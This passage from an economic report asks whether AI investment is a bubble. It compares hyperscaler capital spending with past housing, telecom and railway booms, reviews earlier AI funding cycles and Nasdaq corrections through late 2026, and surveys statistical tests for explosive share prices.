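Slok measures the speed of a boom by how many percentage points of GDP investment gains each year. He puts hyperscaler capex at 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and, using analysts' forecasts, at 3.1% in 2027, a gain of 0.85 points a year. American housing investment grew from 5.1% of GDP in 2002 to 6.6% in 2005, or 0.5 points a year, and telecom investment gained about 0.15 points a year at its fastest. Slok concludes that AI investment is growing almost twice as fast as housing investment did.

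The figure for AI depends on spending that has not happened yet. Between 2023 and 2025, hyperscaler capex rose from 0.6% to 1.4% of GDP by Slok's numbers, or 0.4 points a year, which is slower than housing at its fastest. Most of the acceleration came in 2026, when the share rose by about 1.1 points, to 2.5%. Company accounts already cover three quarters of that year. If the share stayed at 2.5% in 2027, the average rise over 2026 and 2027 would be 0.55 points a year, barely ahead of housing.

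Slok's figure also includes building outside the United States, while the housing figure does not. Counting only 80% of the hyperscalers' spending would reduce 0.85 to about 0.7 and 0.55 to about 0.45. AI investment is therefore likely to exceed housing only if companies spend as much in 2027 as analysts expect. It is much larger than telecom investment under any of these assumptions. It has also grown faster, with the hyperscalers' capex rising by about 75% a year since 2023, compared with about 21% a year for telecom companies between 1995 and 2000.

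Slok left out railway investment, which grew even faster. British railway companies spent well under £10 million on construction in 1843. Even if they had spent £10 million, their spending would have risen from less than 2% of GDP to about 7% in four years, or by roughly 1.3 percentage points a year. AI spending came close to that pace in 2026 but has not sustained it over several years.

### Imported chips and short-lived servers

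Some of the money spent on AI in the United States pays for foreign production. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $30 million. Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when imports of computers and parts rose sharply, they offset much of the investment. The investment share still measures how much money companies have at stake, but it exaggerates how much of the American economy depends on the boom. The exaggeration is smaller for British railways because they spent most of their money on local labourers, bricks and iron.

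Servers also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway lines. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went into data centres, which it expects to last between 7 and 40 years.

Suppose two booms each absorb 2% of GDP a year for five years and then stop. One pays for railway track that loses 3% of its value a year, and the other for servers that lose 25%. Both cost 10% of a year's GDP. At the end of the boom, the track is worth about 9.4% of GDP and the servers about 6.1%. Five years later, if nobody has replaced anything, the track is still worth about 8% and the servers only about 1.5%.

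Net investment is gross investment minus the spending that only replaces old equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year. At that rate, about $224 billion of the $755 billion in their forecast for 2026 would replace old equipment. The remaining $531 billion would be net investment, equal to 1.7% of GDP, compared with 2.4% for gross investment. If all the equipment lasted about six years, net investment would be about 1.8% of GDP. British railways in 1847 were building new lines, so almost all of their spending was net investment, and the gap between them and AI is wider in net investment than in gross investment.

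Old chips may hold their value better than the Wachters assume. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said in September 2026 that when contracts for AI chips expired that quarter, Oracle renewed them or leased the chips to other customers at prices 20% higher than before. Most of those chips were at least four years old, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report of the call with analysts. But those prices reflect a shortage of computing power, and old chips could lose value quickly if the shortage ended.

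### AI's share of the stock market

An industry can dominate the stock market long after its investment boom has ended, so its share of the market doesn't measure the size of the boom. Paul Marsh compares the railroads' 63% of the American stock market in 1900 with technology's 37% at the end of 2024, but the railroads were a mature industry by 1900. Fox found that their capex had fallen to as little as 0.3% of GDP in the depression after 1893.

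The ten largest companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500 at the start of 2026, according to *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026). In March 2000 the ten largest made up a little over a quarter. Marsh found that the biggest American companies accounted for a share of the market similar to today's in the 1930s and 1960s.

AI spending is concentrated in unusually few companies. In 1845 the British stock market listed 186 new railway companies, and dozens of companies shared the telecom spending of 2000. Amazon accounts for more than a quarter of the five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. If it cut its budget in half, their total would fall by about $110 billion, nearly as much as all of America's listed telecom companies spent in 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

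## Have investment cycles in AI itself become shorter?

AI research went through two long funding slumps in the twentieth century, and venture capital for AI dipped again in 2022. Since 2024, AI share prices have also fallen sharply several times and usually recovered within months. These events are weak evidence that AI's cycles are getting shorter, because the first slump was mostly a cut in research budgets, and technology shares fell about as often during the dot-com boom as they have during this one.

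### From research grants to Lisp machines

The US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the early work on AI. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included an AI group.

Such money became scarce over the next decade. In 1966 a government committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, after American agencies had spent about $20 million on it. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with direct military use. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, and most of the country's AI groups lost their funding. DARPA let a five-year, $15 million programme on speech understanding expire in 1976.

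Companies supplied much more of the money in the 1980s. They bought expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called XCON to choose the parts for each customer's order, saving an estimated tens of millions of dollars a year. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

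Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, had sales of more than $100 million in 1986. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well enough, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics followed in 1993. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers, because the rules were costly to update and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought, according to a count by the technology writer Harvey Newquist.

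Governments also funded this boom. Japan started its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. The United States responded with a ten-year plan to spend about $1 billion on military computing and AI, and Britain with a £350 million programme. DARPA cut its AI spending from 1987, so public and private funding fell at the same time.

### Why a budget cut is a poor comparison for a crash

The timing of changes in research funding depends on budget rules as well as on what people believe about the technology. Suppose an agency gives ten laboratories $1 million a year each, on three-year grants that expire at different times. If officials lose faith in the field and stop renewing grants, spending falls from $10 million a year to zero over three years. A share price could reflect the same change of opinion within a day. The slump of the 1970s therefore looks slow partly because grants and programmes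 last for years.

A few officials also made the funding decisions. Lighthill's report was one man's assessment, and the 1969 law applied to all military research. Nobody could resell a grant at a higher price or borrow against it, so most theories of share-price booms do not apply to the 1970s.

The 1980s are a somewhat better comparison, because companies were spending their own money and a few, including Symbolics, sold shares to the public. But large companies such as Digital Equipment did much of the work, and their share prices depended on many other things. There is no standard share index for AI companies of the 1980s to compare with the railway and bicycle indexes.

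### Deep learning and the dip of 2022

The next rise began in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by people, and "deep learning" means using networks with many layers. Google bought the Toronto researchers' company in 2013 and the London company DeepMind in 2014.

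According to Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual collection of statistics, worldwide private investment in AI fell nearly 27% in 2022, to $91.9 billion. This was the first annual fall in a decade, but investment was still about 18 times its 2013 level.

Rising interest rates explain much of the dip. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4% during 2022, and venture capital for start-ups of every kind fell by about a third, according to the data company Crunchbase. AI start-ups did slightly better than the rest. Technology shares also fell. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 36% between November 2021 and December 2022, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 66% by October 2022.

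OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Nasdaq 100 was within weeks of its low. Private AI investment changed little in 2023 and grew by more than 40% in 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, more than 40% of all the private money AI companies raised in 2022.

| Cycle | Main source of money | Build-up | Downturn | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI research | Governments | 1963 to about 1970 | Early 1970s to about 1980 | Millions of dollars a year |
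| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Companies and governments | 1980 to 1987 | 1987 to about 1993 | Billions of dollars by 1988 |
| Deep learning | Venture capital and large companies | 2012 to 2021 | 2022 to 2023 | About $125 billion of private investment in 2021 |
| Generative AI | Hyperscalers, venture capital and the stock market | From November 2022 | None yet in spending | About $800 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026 |

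The table does not show AI booms coming steadily closer together. The first three peaks came around 1970, in 1987 and in 2021, so the gap between them doubled from about 17 years to 34. If October 2026 turns out to be the next peak, the latest gap will be only five years, provided the 2022 dip counts as the end of a boom. If the dip was a pause in a single boom that began in 2012, the latest gap will be almost 40 years.

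Build-up times show no clear trend either. Expert systems took about seven years to peak and deep learning took nine. The present boom had lasted just under four years when share prices peaked in October 2026, but spending was still rising. The 2022 downturn was much shorter than the two before it, but it was also the only one caused mainly by higher interest rates.

### Share-price swings since 2024

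Daily share prices allow much more precise dates. The table lists the main falls in the Nasdaq 100 since it passed its 2021 record in December 2023, measured by closing prices.

| Episode | Previous record | Low, or first close 10% down | Fall | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 10 July 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 14% | November 2024 |
| DeepSeek shock | December 2024 | 27 January 2025 | 3% in one day | Mid-February 2025 |
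| Tariff bear market | 19 February 2025 | 8 April 2025 | 23% | 24 June 2025 |
| First correction of 2026 | – | 27 March 2026 | At least 10% | By June 2026 |
| Second correction of 2026 | June 2026 | 29 July 2026 | At least 10% | September 2026 |
| Third correction of 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 19.8% | None by 4 December |

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and it reported a very low cost for training one of that model's predecessors. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia's customers might buy less. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The Nasdaq 100 fell only 3% and reached a new record within three weeks. Nvidia did not set a new record until June, partly because its shares fell again in the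 meantime.

President Trump's tariffs caused that fall. The Nasdaq 100 dropped 23% in seven weeks, then gained 12% on 9 April 2025 after he suspended many of the tariffs. The index took eleven weeks to rise from its low to a new record.

*The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the index's closing values for the first two corrections of 2026. The index closed at 23,132.77 on 27 March, about a month after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and oil prices became unstable, then climbed by at least 30% to its June record.

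The July correction had more to do with AI. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (2026) lists worries about AI spending, Chinese competition and high share prices. The Nasdaq 100 closed at 27,192 on 29 July, 10% to 13% below its June record. The Nasdaq Composite was back at a record on 21 September, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). The same week, the Nasdaq 100 set its first record since June.

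A list that counts every fall in AI shares as the end of an AI boom would include at least two that probably resulted from tariffs and war and had little to do with AI. The companies kept increasing their spending throughout, so none of the recoveries in share prices began a new round of investment.

### Autumn 2026

The Nasdaq 100 reached a record close of 31,224.47 on 6 October. Chip shares weakened during the month, and on 30 October Intel fell 28.6% after forecasting fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, less than the $16.5 billion it had just reported. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 7.2% that day. The Nasdaq 100 was briefly 10% below its record but closed 9.1% below it.

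Measured by the daily closes of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, the fall became a correction on Monday 2 November (Phillips, 2026, *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018*). Several candidates who opposed new data centres won in that month's midterm elections, so investors also had to consider tighter limits on building. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly left the company. By 17 November, QQQ had closed as much as 14.8% below its record.

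Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, listed its shares on Thursday 19 November in the biggest public share offering ever. The shares cost $83 at issue, rose as high as $115.10 and closed up 17%. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reports that they fell 8.5% the next day, to $88.91. Investors had hoped that a successful listing would bring buyers back to AI shares, but the rest of the market kept falling.

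Friday 20 November was the worst day of the sell-off. Nvidia lost 14%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%, its seventh loss in a row. QQQ ended the week down 10.5%.

#### Did the index close in a bear market?

Reports that the Nasdaq 100 entered a bear market that day were accurate for its lowest price during trading but not for its close. The index fell to about 24,910, 20.2% below its record, then recovered slightly. Lange (2026), in *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*, puts the close at 19.84% below the record. That was about 50 points above 24,979.58, the highest close that would have counted as a bear market.

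The distinction makes little difference to investors, who lost almost exactly a fifth of their money either way. It does affect historical comparisons, because autumn 2026 counts as a bear market only if the decline is measured using the day's lowest prices rather than closing prices.

Huang returned to Nvidia, whose shares rose 31% on Monday 23 November, and the Nasdaq 100 gained more than 6%. But Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the Nasdaq 100 dropped almost 5% in early trading before closing only 0.64% lower, at 26,046.90. The index stayed above the previous Friday's low, according to *US-Börsen* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA. The low point so far is therefore 20 November, although some accounts place it on 25 November.

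Bargain hunters bought AI shares on 27 November, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 ended the month at 27,065.43. That was 8% above its low ten days earlier. AI shares rose again on 1 December, when the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices gained 8.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

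The rally ended on 4 December, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below target. That implies a target of about $62 billion.

Nvidia fell 7.8% that day, partly because it was expected to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% an hour before the close, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors were selling AI shares rather than shares in general. The Nasdaq Composite still closed 2.5% above its 25 November level.

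### How closely does 2026 resemble 2000?

*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compares seven technology companies that were prominent in both booms. The table shows how far each had fallen from its high by the end of 2000, and how far it had fallen from its 2026 high by about 20 November.

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
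| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| **Average** | **52%** | **51%** |

The averages are almost identical, and Mackintosh argues that nobody could tell from these figures alone which year the bubble burst. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, nearly 15% by the end of 2000 and 12% in 2026. In both years investors moved money from technology into safer industries.

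The resemblance is much weaker across the whole technology market. The Nasdaq Composite ended 2000 about 51% below its peak, but the Nasdaq 100 has not closed more than 20% below its peak. Six of Mackintosh's seven companies make chips or other hardware, and hardware makers have done far worse this year than the rest of the index. *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Bloomberg figures that attribute more than 60% of the Nasdaq 100's fall by 25 November to six chip companies, including about 23% to Nvidia alone. Apple, which depends less on data centres, overtook Nvidia in October as the world's most valuable company.

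Mackintosh's list also includes only companies that survived. Adding failed companies such as Pets.com would raise the average for 2000. No one yet knows which companies might fail after 2026.

Another difference, Mackintosh notes, is that a recession followed the dot-com crash. It hurt companies unconnected to the internet and helped cause a second large fall in shares in 2001. In late 2026 the American economy was still growing, though employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November.

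#### Is demand still growing?

Sales figures from chip and server makers are the best evidence that the boom has not ended. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, about twice as much as a year earlier, and it forecast $130 billion for the next one. The computer maker Dell raised its forecast for the year after strong results. Even Intel, whose weak forecast set off the fall of 30 October, said data-centre customers wanted more chips than it could supply. Hyperscaler capex is still growing, and Amazon repeated in October that it would spend about $220 billion in 2026.

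But these figures measure spending on AI equipment, which is weak evidence about what comes next because it can keep rising after share prices start to fall. After the Nasdaq peaked in 2000, Cisco's quarterly sales rose for about ten more months. In November 2026, AI suppliers' share prices had been falling for only six weeks.

Revenue from the people and businesses that use AI is a better test, because it must eventually pay for the equipment. OpenAI's two flat months are therefore more worrying than a dip in chip orders would be. But that is only two months at one company, whose latest model got a muted response, and customers may have switched to a competitor. AI spending has also left Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spending more cash than their businesses bring in, according to the Bloomberg report.

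Some of the autumn's fall had other causes, including the expectation that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December. Shares of Nvidia, the index's largest chipmaker, also moved sharply on Huang's departure and return and on a Senate inquiry into how the company's chips reached China. The size of the drawdown therefore does not measure how much faith investors have lost in AI.

### Do frequent corrections mean faster cycles?

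Three corrections in a year is unusual. Phillips counted every time QQQ closed at least 10% below a record since the fund began trading in 1999, and found three or more such corrections in only two other years, 2000 and 2018. After the last of four corrections in 2000, the fund lost 83% and did not reach a new record until 2016, whereas after the last of three in 2018, it lost 23% and was back at a record by April 2019.

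The dot-com boom had many corrections before that final one. By closing prices, the Nasdaq Composite fell at least 10% from a record on these occasions:

| Fall | Size |
|---|---|
| June to July 1996 | 17% |
| January to April 1997 | 13% |
| October to December 1997 | 14% |
| July to October 1998 | 30% |
| July to August 1999 | About 13% |

Two more falls in the first half of 1999 were so close to 10% that whether they count could depend on the index or measure used. Including QQQ's four corrections in 2000, which had all begun by late March, there were nine to eleven from the start of 1995 to the peak, or about two a year. The Nasdaq 100 has had five in the three years since December 2023, or 1.7 a year. The count for 1995 to 2000 combines two indexes, and QQQ is usually the more volatile of the two, but the comparison gives no sign that corrections have become more frequent from one boom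 to the next.

The stock market fall of 1998 shows the risk of calling the end of a boom too early. The Nasdaq Composite lost 30% in less than three months, as Russia defaulted on its debts and a large hedge fund came close to collapse. That loss was 1.5 times the Nasdaq 100's loss in autumn 2026. Yet the Composite set a new record before the end of the year and then more than doubled. The internet boom ended about 20 months after July 1998, when the fall began.

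Corrections can also become more common simply because prices are more volatile. Imagine an index that grows at a steady underlying rate and otherwise moves at random, with no booms or busts at all. A standard result for such random walks gives the average time from one correction to the next, including the time the index needs to regain its old record:

average gap in years = (*s*² ÷ 2*g*²) × (e^(2*gd* ÷ *s*²) − 1)

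Here *g* is the growth rate, *s* is the annual volatility and *d* is the size of a correction, which is 0.105 for a 10% fall with continuous compounding. With growth of 15% a year and volatility of 15%, the index has a correction about every 18 months. If volatility doubles to 30%, the average gap shrinks to about 10 months, even though the index and the companies in it are growing at the same rate as before.

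Volatility rose in autumn 2026. The VIX index measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month, expressed as an annual rate. It closed at 19.41 on 30 October, and on 25 November it came close to 35 before falling back to 28, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美国股市：逢低买盘助美股收窄跌幅 纳斯达克100指数短暂进入熊市* (2026). Three corrections in one year is still more than the random-walk example would produce on average, even with volatility of 30%, but in real markets corrections cluster in turbulent years.

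The swings since 2024 are therefore weak evidence of whether technology cycles are getting faster. A fall counts as a separate cycle only if it interrupts investment as well as share prices, as the slump after 1987 did. By that standard there has been one AI boom since ChatGPT appeared. If the Nasdaq 100 never regains its October record, the boom's rise in that index will have taken a little over three years and nine months, from 28 December 2022 to 6 October 2026. The comparable rise in the Nasdaq Composite before March 2000 took a little over five years measured from the start of 1995, but less than a year and a half measured from the low of October 1998.

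## Do statistical tests find a bubble in AI share prices?

Of three studies that tested the Nasdaq Composite during the AI boom, one found a bubble and two did not. All three found signs of a bubble in some individual shares, including Nvidia's.

These tests check for explosive behaviour, in which price rises lead to further rises. They require only price data, so economists can apply the same rule to 1999 and 2025. The results mainly help show whether each boom builds up faster than the last.

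### How a rise can lead to a bigger rise

The standard test starts from a simple equation:

this week's price = constant + *d* × last week's price + random news

The coefficient *d*, which researchers estimate from past prices, determines how long the effect of a piece of news lasts. For good news that adds $10 to a share price, the table shows how much of the price would still be due to that news later.

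| Coefficient *d* | After 10 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $3.49 | $0.04 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1.02 | $12.19 | $28.00 |

With a coefficient of 1.00, the price follows a random walk, so the $10 gain lasts but leads to no further gains. Any coefficient above 1 is explosive. With 1.02, for example, the gain grows by 2% a week and almost triples in a year.

Researchers often use the logarithm of the price, so that a price counts as explosive only if its percentage growth speeds up. For example, if the constant is zero and the log price starts from zero, a coefficient of 1.02 means a share 10% above its starting level gains about 0.2% in the next week. A year later, it is 31% above its starting level and gaining about 0.5% a week.

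Chance can push an estimate above 1, so researchers divide the excess by the estimate's standard error, which measures its uncertainty. An estimate of 1.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a test statistic of 2. Researchers then simulate thousands of random walks to see how often chance alone produces a statistic that high. The 5% critical value is the level that the test statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulated walks.

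### Finding the start and end of an episode

A single test over a long period can miss a bubble because the crash offsets the rise. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2007; journal version 2011) deals with this by repeating the test on a window of data that starts with the earliest prices and grows by one observation at a time. An episode starts when the test statistic rises above its critical value and ends when it falls back below.

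A statistical test dated the start of the Nasdaq's explosive growth to June 1995, 18 months before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance". This was a very early warning. An investor who sold in June 1995 would have got a lower price than at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, when the Nasdaq was still higher than at the end of 1995.

An expanding window works badly when the data contain several booms, because later windows include all the earlier crashes. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, therefore move the start of the window as well as the end. With 31 years of monthly prices and a minimum window of 38 months, the expanding window requires 335 regressions, and their method requires 56,280. To date an episode, they take the highest statistic for each month from all the windows that end in that month.

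The moving-window test, applied to the ratio of prices to dividends for the S&P 500 and its predecessors from 1871 to 2010, identified the crash of 1929, the boom of 1954, October 1987, the dot-com boom and the subprime crisis. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the stock market crash of 1974, because an accelerating fall can be explosive too. The expanding-window test found only two episodes. Using these tests to measure the time between booms therefore requires removing the crashes first, and the number of episodes left will still depend on which version of the test is used.

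### Allowing for changes in volatility

The standard test assumes that the typical size of price movements stays the same, so when a market becomes more volatile, a chance run of large gains can look like self-reinforcing growth. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed a version that allows volatility to change and applied it to the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies.

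For 2022 to 2026, the expanding-window test flagged eleven of the twelve. Their version flagged six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron (which makes memory chips) and TSMC (which makes most of the world's advanced chips). The table gives the dates of the main episodes, including an earlier one at Tesla.

| Share | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia (main text) | November 2023 | September 2024 |
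| Nvidia (figure captions) | January 2024 | August 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Continuing when the data ended |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Continuing when the data ended |
| Micron | October 2025 | Continuing when the data ended |

The paper gives two sets of dates for Nvidia's explosive episode, which lasted eight months by one set and eleven by the other, counting the first and last months. Neither end date marks a crash, and Nvidia's shares reached about $147 in November 2024, after both dates. An explosive episode ends when prices stop accelerating, which can happen while they are still rising.

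Sarkar and Wells found that the Nasdaq Composite was explosive from April 1995 to September 2000 but not at any time from 2020 to 2026. The index averages thousands of companies, so a few shares can surge while the index grows at an ordinary rate.

The count of six overstates the evidence for individual shares. Sarkar and Wells use a critical value that about 10% of random walks exceed, so twelve ordinary shares would produce about one false alarm on average. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each share's coefficient over 2022 to 2026, and only Micron's was entirely above 1. Their method also allows only one episode per share, so it could not have detected a second surge at Nvidia.

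### Can a useful technology look like a bubble?

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection to the standard test. The test assumes that share prices follow a random walk when there is no bubble, but they can also rise explosively without one when investors correctly expect a technology to spread.

Suppose investors know that a technology will raise a company's dividends by 30% in ten years. If each year of waiting reduces the value of that gain by about 3%, the expected gain adds about 21% to the share price today. It adds 25% when the higher dividends are five years away and the full 30% just before they arrive. The extra value grows by about 3% each year, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.03. When dividends rise, the ratio of price to dividends returns to normal. A chart of that ratio would appear to show a bubble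 and a bust, although nobody overpaid and the share price did not fall.

Chen and colleagues simulated economies in which a technology spread gradually and there was no bubble. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of such samples. The moving-window test gave false alarms in 93% of samples when applied to share prices with their trend removed, and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. These rates depend on the design of the simulation. In a different simulation, false alarms rose from 10.4% to 29.0% of samples when investors had to learn how productive the technology was.

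The argument explains false alarms during a boom better than it explains busts. In the model, share prices settle at a permanently higher level once the technology has spread, but the Nasdaq fell by 78% after March 2000.

#### Removing the effect of technology

To separate the effect of technology on share prices from that of speculation, Chen and colleagues first measured how the Nasdaq moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology in years when they assume there was no bubble. These years were 1975 to 1990 for comparison with the dot-com boom and 2006 to 2019 for comparison with the AI boom. They used this relationship to estimate what the index should have been worth during each boom, then tested the gap between that estimate and the actual index.

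| Nasdaq data | Test statistic | 10% critical value | 5% critical value | Explosive periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2005, unadjusted | 2.199 | 1.915 | 2.175 | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 |
| 1975–2005, adjusted | 1.952 | 1.918 | 2.175 | December 1999 to March 2000 |
| 1975–2025, unadjusted | 2.199 | 1.996 | 2.239 | November 1999 to March 2000 |
| 2006–2025, adjusted | −0.275 | 1.810 | 2.046 | None |

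After the adjustment, the last four months of the dot-com boom are still explosive, but only narrowly and at the 10% level. The result disappears if the calm period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990. The AI result is more stable. Chen and colleagues found no explosive behaviour with any of the 121 calm periods they tried, although one version that added financial and economic measures did pass the 10% threshold.

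The unadjusted test also found no explosive behavior in the Nasdaq after 2000, so the adjustment is not the reason the tests found no bubble in the AI rally.

#### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Chen and colleagues trust their dot-com result more than their AI result, because a bubble can raise the very measures they use to estimate fundamental value. High share prices make it easier for companies to raise money, and they may spend it on computers and research. The adjustment then treats part of the bubble as technological progress:

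gap that remains = (1 − share absorbed) × bubble

If a bubble adds 40% to share prices and the technology measures absorb three-quarters of that increase, a gap of only 10% remains. If the test finds explosive growth in this smaller gap, the bubble must be at least as large as the gap. If the test finds nothing, there may be no bubble, or the technology measures may have absorbed it.

This problem is especially serious for AI because the boom consists largely of spending on computers. From 2006 to 2019, a 10% increase in information technology investment was associated with a Nasdaq about 23% higher, holding productivity and patents constant. Building more data centres therefore raises the index's estimated fundamental value whether or not customers pay to use them. By this method, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below its fundamental value from 2020 to 2025, but if companies are overbuilding,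 the method overestimates that value.

### Different answers for the same shares

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, found bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in six of the "Magnificent Seven" large technology companies. The six were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, and the exception was Apple. They used the moving-window test, which two of them had helped develop, on data from January 2017 to January 2025. In *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), they again report "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the seven companies' shares.

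The table compares their results with those of the other two studies. Chen and colleagues' Nasdaq row covers only the AI boom, but their results for individual shares include earlier episodes, such as Tesla's in 2020 and 2021.

| | Basele and colleagues | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, unadjusted | Chen and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | Yes | No | No | No |
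| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apple | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tesla | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No share gets the same result in all four columns. The results differ partly because the studies cover different periods and partly because the researchers adjusted for different factors before testing. Basele and colleagues controlled for movements in the market and the industry, while Chen and colleagues adjusted for each company's revenue and research spending. The latter adjustment fitted Apple poorly, which makes its only positive result doubtful. The choice of test also matters, since Sarkar and Wells's count fell from eleven shares to six when they applied a different test to the same data.

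The evidence of a bubble is strongest for Nvidia, Alphabet and Tesla, which have three positive results each, though two of Tesla's may reflect the surge in its share price in 2020 and 2021 rather than the AI boom. The evidence for a bubble across the whole Nasdaq is much weaker because it rests on one study whose data ended in January 2025.

### Can the shape of a boom predict its end?

Log-periodic models try to forecast when a bubble will end. They assume that as investors copy one another, prices accelerate towards a critical time and swing up and down at ever shorter intervals. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of ways to diagnose an AI bubble, give the standard formula:

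log price = *A* + *B*(*T* − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*T* − *t*)^*m* × cos[*ω* log(*T* − *t*) − *φ*]

Here *t* is the current date and *T* is the critical time, when a crash is most likely. The term with *B* produces the accelerating rise, and the term with *C* adds the swings. Because the swings depend on the logarithm of the time remaining, each is shorter than the one before by the same proportion.

For example, suppose a share price has peaks 8 months apart and then 4 months apart. The next gaps should be 2 months, 1 month and so on, which add up to 4 months. The model therefore puts the critical time 4 months after the latest peak. If that peak had come a month later, making the second gap 5 months, the forecast wait would have doubled to more than 8 months. Real share prices rarely have such clear peaks.

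Researchers must estimate all seven unknowns in the formula from one noisy series of prices. Wang and Chen warn that the estimates can be unstable, that they depend on the period chosen and that loose limits on the unknowns produce false alarms. Under the theory, a crash becomes more likely as the critical time approaches, but a bubble can pass that time without one.

The models have had both successes and failures. In July 2009 the physicist Didier Sornette, who did much to develop them, and his colleagues forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month. But in 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a related formula to forecast a severe fall in American shares lasting into 2004. The S&P 500 instead gained 26% in 2003. Measuring the models' success rate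 would require a complete list of forecasts, including the forgotten ones, rather than these two well-known examples.

Looking for signs outside the stock market has not worked better so far. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) tested whether patterns in scientific citations and market data from 1994 to 2001 could help forecast an AI bubble. The dot-com patterns did not carry over to AI, and the paper concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble at all.

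### What a price record cannot reveal

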